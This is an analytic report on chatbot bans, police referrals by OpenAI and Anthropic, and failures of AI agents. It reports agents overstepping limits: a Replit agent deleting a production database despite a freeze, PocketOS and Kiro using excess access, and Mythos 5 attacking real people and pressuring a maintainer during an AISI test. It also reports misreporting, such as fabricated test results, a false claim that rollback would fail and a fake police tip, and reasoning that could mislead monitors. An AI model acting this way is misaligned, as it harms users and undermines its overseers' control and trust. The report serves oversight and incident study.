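If the ban had worked, OpenAI would have learned nothing more about the shooter after June 2025. But she returned to the service, and the company held new evidence about her without connecting it to the old. OpenAI could have left the account open and monitored it, but it would have kept serving someone it suspected of violent intentions. A ban is safer if someone who can stay in touch with the person is told about it. OpenAI says it tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence. It began notifying parents about such bans in July 2026, more than a year after it banned the shooter.

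Evasion is hard to prevent because a banned user can keep trying. If a company detects 80% of the new accounts that banned users open, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all five accounts opened by one person is 0.8^5, or 33%. That person therefore has a 67% chance of keeping at least one. The chance of evasion would be lower if the company learned from each attempt and higher if the user did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives an example of such learning by a scam network, which asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

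A ban also covers only one company's products. OpenAI says that after a series of safe replies, the shooter wrote that she disliked the newer version of ChatGPT and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. The company offers this as evidence that its updates had not made violent content easier to get. But if she did switch, the danger continued on another service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a later edition of the same series, describes the same pattern among organised abusers, who seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

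Companies could share lists of people they have banned for violence, which would make it harder for those people to switch to another chatbot. But one company's mistake could then shut someone out of every major chatbot. Even an accurate list would not cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because there is no account to close and no reviewer to check flagged conversations.

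For a person in crisis, a ban removes a source of harm without replacing it with anything. It also cuts off any useful advice the chatbot was giving, including suggestions to seek professional help. A ban could also make some delusions worse. ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him. If OpenAI had suddenly closed his account without explanation, he might have taken that as confirmation.

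### Wrongful bans and weak appeals

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which is the best evidence that companies often ban people they later let back in. What each person loses depends on what the account contained. A casual user may lose an afternoon, while someone who keeps research notes, drafts or code in a chatbot can lose months of work if the company restricts data exports.

An appeal can fail even when the user has strong evidence, as a well-documented case from outside the chatbot industry shows. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account, which held his email, photographs and phone service. The police investigated and found no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, although he had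 more evidence than most people can bring to an appeal.

For businesses, one decision can affect many people. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for software developers, cites reports of a whole company losing access to Claude. It argues that appeals, administrators' controls and billing may then fall out of sync. The post is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but Anthropic's own help page describes organisations on hold and gives their members a button to request a review.

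OpenAI's rules also forbid "unsolicited safety testing". This lets the company stop people who look for weaknesses to exploit, but it could also cover outside researchers. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers in crisis and found that parents often received no notice. Banning such testers would deprive both the company and the public of a source of information about the company's failures.

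Large platforms reverse a higher share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. Platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged internally, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), while Anthropic granted 10.6% of appeals. The comparison is rough because the EU figure covers removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts. Anthropic's lower rate may mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them.

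An outside body could settle that by looking at the same evidence as the company, but experience with social media is discouraging. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes between users and platforms under EU law, depends on the platforms to send it the disputed material. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the platforms are unable or unwilling to do so in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts.

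A company can improve its appeals process without delaying action against dangerous users. It can suspend an account at once and have a different reviewer check the decision within a few days, before the suspension becomes permanent. In the meantime, it can give the user a reason and a copy of their harmless work. Checking every ban a second time would be impractical at Anthropic's volume, but the company received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. If each took 15 minutes, about 70 people working eight-hour days could handle them. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal.

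## Reports to the police, from February 2026

OpenAI can reverse a ban, but it doesn't control what happens after it gives a user's name to the police. In February 2026, someone OpenAI had banned but not reported to the police carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, which made the company's rule for such reports a public issue.

### How OpenAI's threshold changed

A police referral is the last step in OpenAI's review process. The company's investigators who receive a case need a rule for deciding when a danger is serious enough to report.

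In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it reports users to the police if their chats point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers look for | A threat | A risk |
| Kind of harm | Serious physical harm to others | Harm to others |
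| How soon | Imminent | Imminent |
| How believable | Not mentioned | Credible |
| Whether the user must state a target, means and timing | Not mentioned | No |
| What OpenAI does | "May refer" the case | Notifies the police |

The flexibility about target, means and timing probably matters most. A dangerous user may well leave out the victim, the weapon or the date, and a test that required all three could keep the case from the police.

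OpenAI kept the word "imminent", but it told the Canadian government that it would now report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, which it banned almost eight months before the attack. Few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. OpenAI's staff may now treat a danger as imminent if an attack could come at any time, or they may largely disregard the word.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

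OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo. That is about two a day, from a service with a billion weekly users. The company announced the number on October 30 and said the referrals had made "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many reports concerned a specific person, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no total for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the April criteria led to more referrals. The countries matter because police forces differ in how they treat a person in crisis, and some treat political speech as a crime.

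Even a quarter without attacks would be hard to interpret. Suppose each of 200 reported people had a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. Without any referrals, there would be about four attacks on average, and the chance of none would be 0.98^200, or 1.8%. If each person's chance was only 0.2%, there would be a 67% chance of no attack even if OpenAI had reported nobody. An absence of attacks is therefore good evidence of the referrals' effectiveness only if the people reported were dangerous, and outsiders don't know whether they were.

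Police can also approach the company. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI reports possible dangers to the police far more often than governments send it emergency requests.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with a new edition every six months. The report will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and investigate violence, and will include anonymised examples and data to support its findings. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular measure, such as referrals by country, and will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful". The most useful addition would be the outcome of each referral, including those in which the police found nothing.

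### An arrest in Brazil and a sentence in Florida

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim about violent plots. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai* (2026) reports that he looked up poisons and considered hiring a gunman. He allegedly wanted to avoid paying child support, according to Diário do Nordeste's *ChatGPT* (2026).

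OpenAI gave information about the user to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him on June 19 in the countryside around São Gabriel da Palha. According to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*, he allegedly meant to act the next day, which would mean OpenAI's report arrived barely in time. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how much of the two months was spent on detection, on review, or on passing the information through two governments.

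The farmer left custody on August 13, after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and, as Rijo reports, argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right about what OpenAI handed over, the objection is serious. A question about poison reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested poison, or if the user was writing a crime story with it. The chatbot's replies are also the only evidence of whether it encouraged a plan, so a referral that omits them gives the police a case against the user while hiding any failure of the product.

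OpenAI's other example was a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* probably describes the same case. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, he received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. His sentence is better evidence of a real danger than an arrest alone. But OpenAI chose both examples, and two cases out of 200 don't show how the rest turned out.

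### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays the San Francisco Standard's account of a case from August. On a Friday afternoon, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. By September 4, he had not been arrested or charged.

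More than three and a half days, including a weekend, passed between the message and the report. The delay could have been fatal if the threat was real, and if staff waited because they doubted it, the report is harder to justify. Common Dreams, which dates the call to the previous year, reports that Anthropic told the police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts. Without transcripts, the officers had to rely on the company's judgement of a threat against itself.

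The Florida case began at 5:10 on a Saturday morning, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had a new gun. According to Brinsa's summary of her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them because of their severity, and Anthropic alerted law enforcement. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a second-degree felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

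Her explanation could matter legally because Florida makes it a second-degree felony to send a written threat of a mass shooting in any manner that lets another person view it. If the charge rests on that law, the court may have to decide whether a private chat with an AI system meets that condition. Prosecutors could argue that it does because Anthropic's terms allow staff to read flagged chats. On that view, the company's own safety review would help make a private, diary-like message a crime.

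| Case | What the user allegedly wrote | Time from message to report | User's side | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espírito Santo, Brazil (OpenAI) | Plans to kill his son, over two months | Unknown | Lawyer denies guilt | 54 days in custody, then a bracelet and an order to stay away from his son |
| Palm Beach area, Florida (OpenAI) | That he would kill his ex-girlfriend within the month | Unknown | Unknown | Eight years' probation, two years' electronic monitoring |
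| San Francisco (Anthropic) | That he had a rifle and a target, Anthropic's chief executive | Friday afternoon to Tuesday, 9 a.m. | A joke | Account ban; no arrest or charge by September 4 |
| Lee County, Florida (Anthropic) | That she would shoot up the sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun | Unknown | A diary | Arrest and a felony charge |

A Tom's Hardware story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) counted the Florida chat as at least the third that Anthropic had reported to police since August. In December, Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) described records of at least nine police reports that year over threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five of the reports concerned threats made in Claude conversations. Anthropic gave police those users' identifying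 information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

Focal News is a small local outlet, but if its account is accurate, Anthropic used a lower threshold for reporting threats against itself than OpenAI's published test, which requires a credible risk. Many employers would call the police about any threat to their staff, however doubtful, but an ordinary employer cannot search the private conversations of millions of people for such threats.

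In the cases above, people decided to call the police. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude models sent a false tip to the police during testing. A company that let its model contact the police directly would need to prevent made-up tips as well as ordinary misjudgements.

### What companies publish about their thresholds

Brinsa, a consultant, complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that do not meet that standard. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case. Outsiders can at least compare OpenAI's conduct with its April wording.

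The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *AI Accomplices?* by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno on November 23, 2026. The paper examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say publicly about how they handle violent content. The choice of companies is useful because a single rule for referrals to the police would have very different effects at each. Anthropic runs Claude on systems it controls and can review a flagged chat. Meta has released Llama models that anyone can download, and it doesn't see the conversations when other people run them. Baidu is a Chinese company, and a report to the police there could expose a user to punishment for speech that would be legal elsewhere.

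Earlier that year, Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, gave reasons why developers struggle to keep their promises to act responsibly: most computer scientists admit that they do not understand how these systems reach their answers, every interaction is unique, and responsibility is spread among executives and designers. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are an example of the last problem, as the parties still dispute who decided not to call the police.

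### The therapist's duty to warn

OpenAI argues in those lawsuits that it had no legal duty to alert anyone. The closest precedent in American law concerns psychotherapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He informed the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

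In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect a patient's potential victims. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

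American law does not usually make one person responsible for preventing another's crime. The court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A court would therefore have to find a comparable relationship between a chatbot company and a user before extending the duty to OpenAI.

The comparison has some merit. Some users tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, so the company may have the only warning of an attack. Once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and banned the user for violence, the company can hardly claim it didn't know of the risk. The burden of making a report is also very small compared with the harm an attack could cause.

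A chatbot reviewer sees only text and may have five minutes to read it, while a therapist examines the patient in person, is trained to judge danger, and can ask more questions. Even psychiatrists are poor at predicting violence, as the American Psychiatric Association told the court in *Tarasoff*. The court replied that therapists need only meet the standard of their profession. Chatbot reviewers have no such standard, and if courts waited for one to develop, the companies would in effect set it.

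California later narrowed the therapist's liability by statute to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A Californian therapist who heard only general fantasies about a shooting might not be liable to the eventual victims, so the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases have good reason to stress their allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a threat against "real people". OpenAI's April criteria go further than the statute by allowing a report even when the user has not named a target.

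The facts of *Tarasoff* also show the risk of relying on police referrals. The psychologist told the police about his patient, who still went on to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. A chatbot company that knows the likely victim's name could try to warn that person too, though it may have no contact details and could frighten someone over a joke.

### The duty to report child abuse material

US federal law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know it is on their service. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. At that rate, it makes more than 300 of these reports for every police referral over violence.

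The duty is easier to apply to abuse images than it would be to talk of violence. The images are illegal in themselves, while most writing about violence is legal, and companies can detect known images by checking against a catalogue. Reports also go first to NCMEC, which passes them to the appropriate police force. Mistakes still happen, as with the San Francisco father who had photographed his son for a doctor.

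No equivalent body collects chatbot companies' reports of violent threats. Such a body could notice when a user banned from ChatGPT moved to Claude, which neither company can do alone. It could also send doubtful cases to a mental health team. But it would hold files on many harmless people, and like a shared list of bans, it could spread one company's mistakes to others.

European law comes closer to a general duty. Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It need only suspect that such a crime is likely, a lower threshold than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service when it answers a private message, because the law was written for websites and platforms.

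### Privacy law and the cost of looking

Privacy law gives companies a reason to report less. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops communication providers from giving the contents of messages to the government without legal process. Providers may do so, but don't have to, when they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It is unclear whether the Act covers chats between a user and the provider's own model, but a cautious company would want its referrals to fit the exception. This may be one reason OpenAI kept the word "imminent".

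The problem is similar in South Korea, according to the lawyer 정 (2026) in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. No Korean statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime. A company that doesn't report can still face a negligence claim, though a court would have to find that it had a duty to act before holding it liable. If the company reports, the user can claim an intrusion on privacy and dispute whether the danger met the privacy law's exception for urgent threats to life or body.

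정 also describes a paradox. A company that uses software and human reviewers to find dangerous conversations could bear heavier responsibility than one that never looked, because a court may see it as the party in control of the danger. American law contains a similar risk, since courts can hold a company liable if it takes on the protection of others and does it carelessly, at least where this increases the danger or someone relied on that protection.

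On its own, this argument would reward the least careful companies. The American rule on child abuse material has the same weakness, because it requires providers to report material they know about but does not require anyone to search for it.

A company that refused to monitor conversations could still be sued. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also challenge ChatGPT's design, and a court can examine what a chatbot wrote whether or not anyone at the company read it. Claims about design are weaker in South Korea because, as 정 explains, product liability there covers manufactured movable goods, a category an online model hardly fits. A Korean company might therefore have more to gain from not monitoring.

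Lawmakers could remove the incentive to stay ignorant of threats by requiring large chatbot companies to monitor for them, or by giving legal protection to those that monitor carefully. That protection would need limits, because a company that could be liable for a missed attack but never for a mistaken report would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases.

정 suggests that companies settle in advance who makes the decision and how to weigh the detail of a threat, the identity of the target and the timing. They should then keep a record of their reasons that nobody can alter later. Such a record would have been valuable in the Tumbler Ridge case. It makes it harder for a company to hide a warning, and a company that acted carefully can use it to show that its decision was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

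### Demands for new rules

Prosecutors have begun to press for more referrals. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes letters that Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent on December 3 to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys.

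The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could help with gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. If a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent, the prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation a role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms. They want companies to publish their firearm policies in one place, audit them, and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.

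The letters criticise OpenAI because its policies do not oblige it to tell the police when a user reveals plans to hurt someone. OpenAI's April post describes such reports as its practice, but OpenAI can change this practice at any time, and its investigators still decide which cases qualify. The letters request meetings and have no legal force.

Florida's attorney general has gone further by pushing a proposal that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in criminal activity, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Because the proposal targets what a chatbot does, a company could reduce its liability by making its model refuse more reliably, whereas a penalty for failing to report would mainly encourage more reports.

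The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against six of the seven categories of online harm in Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Testers made 420 multi-turn attempts to obtain harmful content, and 145 (35%) fully succeeded. The audit did not test whether a company would notice the attempts or tell anyone about them. Both matter for public safety because a refusal denies a dangerous user some help but does not stop them from pursuing their plan.

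### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that the police prevent it once they know, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a mistaken report. A report does more good than harm if

*peH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken report, and the police would prevent half of the attacks they are warned about, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 in 500 chance of attacking. Nearly everyone near that threshold is harmless, but the deaths that reports might prevent outweigh the harm of the mistaken ones. This is the strongest argument for a low threshold, and it explains why OpenAI's silence about Tumbler Ridge looks so bad in hindsight.

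However, *e* and *C* do not stay fixed as reports increase. Police who receive hundreds of false alarms for each real plan will give each report less attention, so many weak reports could make the strong ones less useful. If the police's chance of preventing an attack fell from 50% to 5%, the company should report only people with more than about a 1 in 50 chance of attacking.

The harm of a mistaken report also depends on how the police respond. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, went to Andrew Finch's home after a hoax call about a killing there, and an officer shot and killed him. A chatbot report is more reliable than an anonymous hoax, but it can also lead officers to arrive expecting an armed and violent person. Someone in a mental health crisis may be the least able to respond calmly to them.

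Most mistakes do less damage but can still be serious. The Western Journal reports that a deputy arrested a 13-year-old boy at school in Florida after the boy asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend. He said he was "just trolling". The sheriff's office called it another "joke" that had created an emergency on campus. Monitoring software at the school flagged the message, so the case is not evidence about OpenAI's judgement. But it shows how quickly a message to a chatbot can lead to an arrest, even though a child's bad joke and a real plan can look the same in a single message.

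A lower threshold may also discourage people from writing honestly. Suppose 60 of a company's dangerous users reveal enough to cause alarm, and the company reports half of them. If it lowers the threshold and reports 80%, the number rises from 30 to 48. But if 23 of the 60 hear about the reports and stay silent or move to another product, the company will report only about 30 of the remaining 37, the same number as before. Some who stop writing may also lose help with their plans, which would be a benefit. Others may never have intended to act on their violent thoughts, and they lose a place to talk about them.

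Research on therapists gives this concern some support. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. This may be because patients stopped confiding in therapists, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. One comparison between states is far from conclusive, and using a chatbot is different from seeing a therapist, but the estimate is a reason to doubt that a stricter duty to report would necessarily save lives.

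The choice of whom to tell can matter as much as the threshold for reporting. If the alarm is false, a phone call from a trained crisis worker does less harm than an armed visit, so a company can justify it on weaker evidence. For teenagers, a parent may be a better first contact. OpenAI is working on notices to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeated discussion of violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). An immediate threat with a weapon still calls for the police. In the Brazilian case, the boy's father was the suspect, so notifying him would have alerted him to the suspicion.

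Whichever contact it chooses, OpenAI needs to learn what happened after each report. A detective may find a weapon and a written plan, or may find that the user was writing a novel. Without knowing the outcome, OpenAI's investigators cannot tell whether their threshold for reporting is too high or too low. Police may have to withhold details during an investigation, but they could at least tell the company later whether the concern was justified.

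## Stopping and undoing the actions of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

A chatbot's bad advice about a computer does no damage until someone follows it, but an agent can carry out the same mistake itself and may finish before anyone looks. Stopping the agent at that point prevents further damage but doesn't restore deleted files. In two incidents in July 2025, coding agents destroyed a user's data and were then wrong about whether it could be recovered.

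### How Gemini lost a user's files

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that works through a computer's command line, where typed commands create, move and delete files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost his files while trying it out on July 21, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. He had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. Gemini correctly replied that it could not rename the folder while working inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

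The table is based on Gupta's account, as summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), and on Vanlightly's description of the transcript in *Remediation*.

| Step | What Gemini treated as true | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new folder | The folder existed | The command had failed, so there was no folder |
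| Move each file into it | The files were in the new folder | Windows had given every file the same new name, and each one overwrote the last |
| List the old folder | It was empty, so the move was complete | It was empty, but only the last file had survived, under another name |
| Reverse the move | The files could come back from the new folder | There was no such folder and nothing in it to bring back |

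The second step depends on a quirk of the Windows move command. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside it. If the destination doesn't exist, the command renames the file to the destination's name. If "budget", "notes" and "plan" are moved one at a time to a folder called "new" that doesn't exist, "budget" is renamed "new", "notes" then replaces it, and "plan" replaces that, so only the contents of "plan" survive.

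Gemini checked that the old folder was empty, but it would have been empty after a successful move as well as this failed one. Looking for the new folder would have shown which had happened. Gupta blames the lack of such a check after the first command, when no file had yet moved and the mistake would have done no harm.

The attempt at recovery failed for the same reason as the original task. The session that Gemini was rereading wrongly showed that the moves had succeeded, so the obvious way to undo them was to move the files back. Gemini would first have had to discover that the record was wrong, and even then it could not have rebuilt the overwritten files without a copy. It ended by telling Gupta that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

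Vanlightly would not want an agent in that state to even attempt a repair, because it might do more damage. Deleted data sometimes survives on a disk until new data overwrites it, so every further command can reduce the chance that a person with recovery software will find it.

### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to July 18 and adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results.

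The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. The Stack quotes documentation, apparently Replit's own, that includes "any database changes" in what a rollback covers.

Gemini first treated lost files as recoverable. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake, reporting that recoverable data was lost, which could have done as much harm if Lemkin had believed it and started again from nothing. A user should therefore check the platform's documentation or ask its support staff before accepting an agent's account of the damage.

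Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback, a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss edits without changing live code, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation is probably the most valuable, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it even if it ignores an instruction like Lemkin's freeze.

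### Too late, out of control or beyond repair

Wang and colleagues' November 2026 taxonomy has separate categories for failures that nobody had time to stop, failures that continued after someone tried to stop them, and failures that nobody could put right. The table counts the incidents in each category. In high-autonomy incidents, the agent made and carried out decisions itself, while people only delegated, approved or observed.

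| Problem | Incidents, out of 695 | With high autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timely chance to intervene | 60 | 54 | An agent working in Cursor, a code editor, deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds |
| A stop or handoff that does not restore control | 42 | 17 | An Australian telecoms firm's bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it |
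| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted a whole drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin |

One incident can belong to several categories, and the counts cover only failures that became public. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. In the first row, 54 of the 60 cases involve high autonomy, likely because an agent can complete many steps between human checks.

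The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. A stop button would not have saved the PocketOS database, because few people could notice, understand and react to a problem in nine seconds. Restoring a backup would not have recalled the technicians. The Antigravity user needed a backup that the agent could not access.

### Approval and narrow permissions

An approval step makes the agent pause before an action until a person agrees to it. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code can choose which actions need their permission, but that some let it decide more for itself, partly to save time. If an agent takes 400 actions during a task and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all takes about 67 minutes. If only four of the actions could destroy anything, approving just those takes 40 seconds.

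Those four are hard to pick out. A rule that looked for delete commands would have missed Gemini's, which only created a folder and moved files. Gupta would probably have approved those commands, because they were what he had asked for. Approval works when a person can see that an action is wrong, so it does little when the person shares the agent's false belief about the system. People who approve hundreds of requests may also stop reading them, a form of automation bias.

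Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even when no one is watching it. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used an access token, or digital key, issued for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete production data. The same command would have failed with a token limited to managing domains.

Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025 with its coding agent, Kiro. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to live systems, but Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, and it went ahead without the second approval. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only after this outage, which Wang and colleagues count as at least the second such disruption within months.

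If an agent is misbehaving, an administrator can revoke its credentials, the passwords and tokens that give it access. This works without the agent's cooperation, as long as the administrator knows every credential it holds. But revoking access doesn't delete what a system has already copied. Microsoft's Copilot continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private.

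### Stopping an agent and taking over its work

A stop command typed into a chat works only if the model reads and follows it, whereas ending the process shuts down the program that carries out the model's commands, whatever the model would have done next. Wang and colleagues describe a director of alignment at Meta who watched an agent built on OpenClaw keep deleting emails from her inbox despite repeated stop commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

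A stop also has to cover instructions that are waiting to run. In another of the incidents, nobody noticed the instructions queued in a trading agent until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. Halting an agent halfway can also cause damage, for example if a payment has left one account but not reached the other. The software around the agent therefore needs a safe way to finish or cancel each operation.

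A person who takes over from an agent must find out which steps are complete, half done or still pending. The agent's own summary is a weak source for this. Gemini's summary, for example, would have wrongly listed a new folder and a series of successful moves. A log kept by separate software is a better starting point because it records what each command did and whether it failed.

### Backups and rollback

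Vanlightly recommends several methods that databases have long used. A journal records each operation before it takes place, so someone can later reverse it or at least see what happened. Versioning keeps the old copy whenever data changes. A secure read-only backup survives even if the agent damages everything it can alter. The backup must be beyond the agent's control, because an agent can delete backups too, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted the company's volume-level backups along with the database.

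Restoring an old copy also removes good work done since. Suppose a company backs up its database at midnight, an agent corrupts some records at 5 p.m. on Monday, and staff notice at 5 p.m. on Wednesday. Restoring the copy made at the start of Monday discards 65 hours of changes, most of them harmless. With a journal, staff could restore that copy and then reapply the good changes. They would also need to have kept Monday's backup, since Tuesday's and Wednesday's already contain the damage.

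None of this reverses effects outside the system. A recipient can't unread an email, and another customer may already have taken the slot freed by a cancelled booking. The company can then only apologise, correct the record or pay compensation, so approval in advance is most worth the delay for these actions.

### A model that acts against its own answer

On July 28, 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents in a cybersecurity test had access to the open internet and had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.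 The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5. Anthropic's usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off, as the test required, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the released products would behave this way.

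AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. But the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to July 25 to 28, so it had continued for days. Noticing it a day earlier would have given the agents 24 hours less, while halving the response time would have given them only about half an hour less.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulations to find out why the model did this (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

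The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In the replays they were, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for this conclusion were invalid, and it had used the same kind of reasoning in July, when the people were real. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it believes nothing is real. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since someone who reads only the model's reasoning may mistake an attack for a harmless exercise.

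The answer to a direct question could still be useful if something other than the acting model used it. A company could ask a separate copy of the model whether each risky action would harm someone, and have software block the action if the answer was yes. The company would first have to measure how much harmless work this blocked, and how often the second copy let harmful actions through for the same bad reasons.

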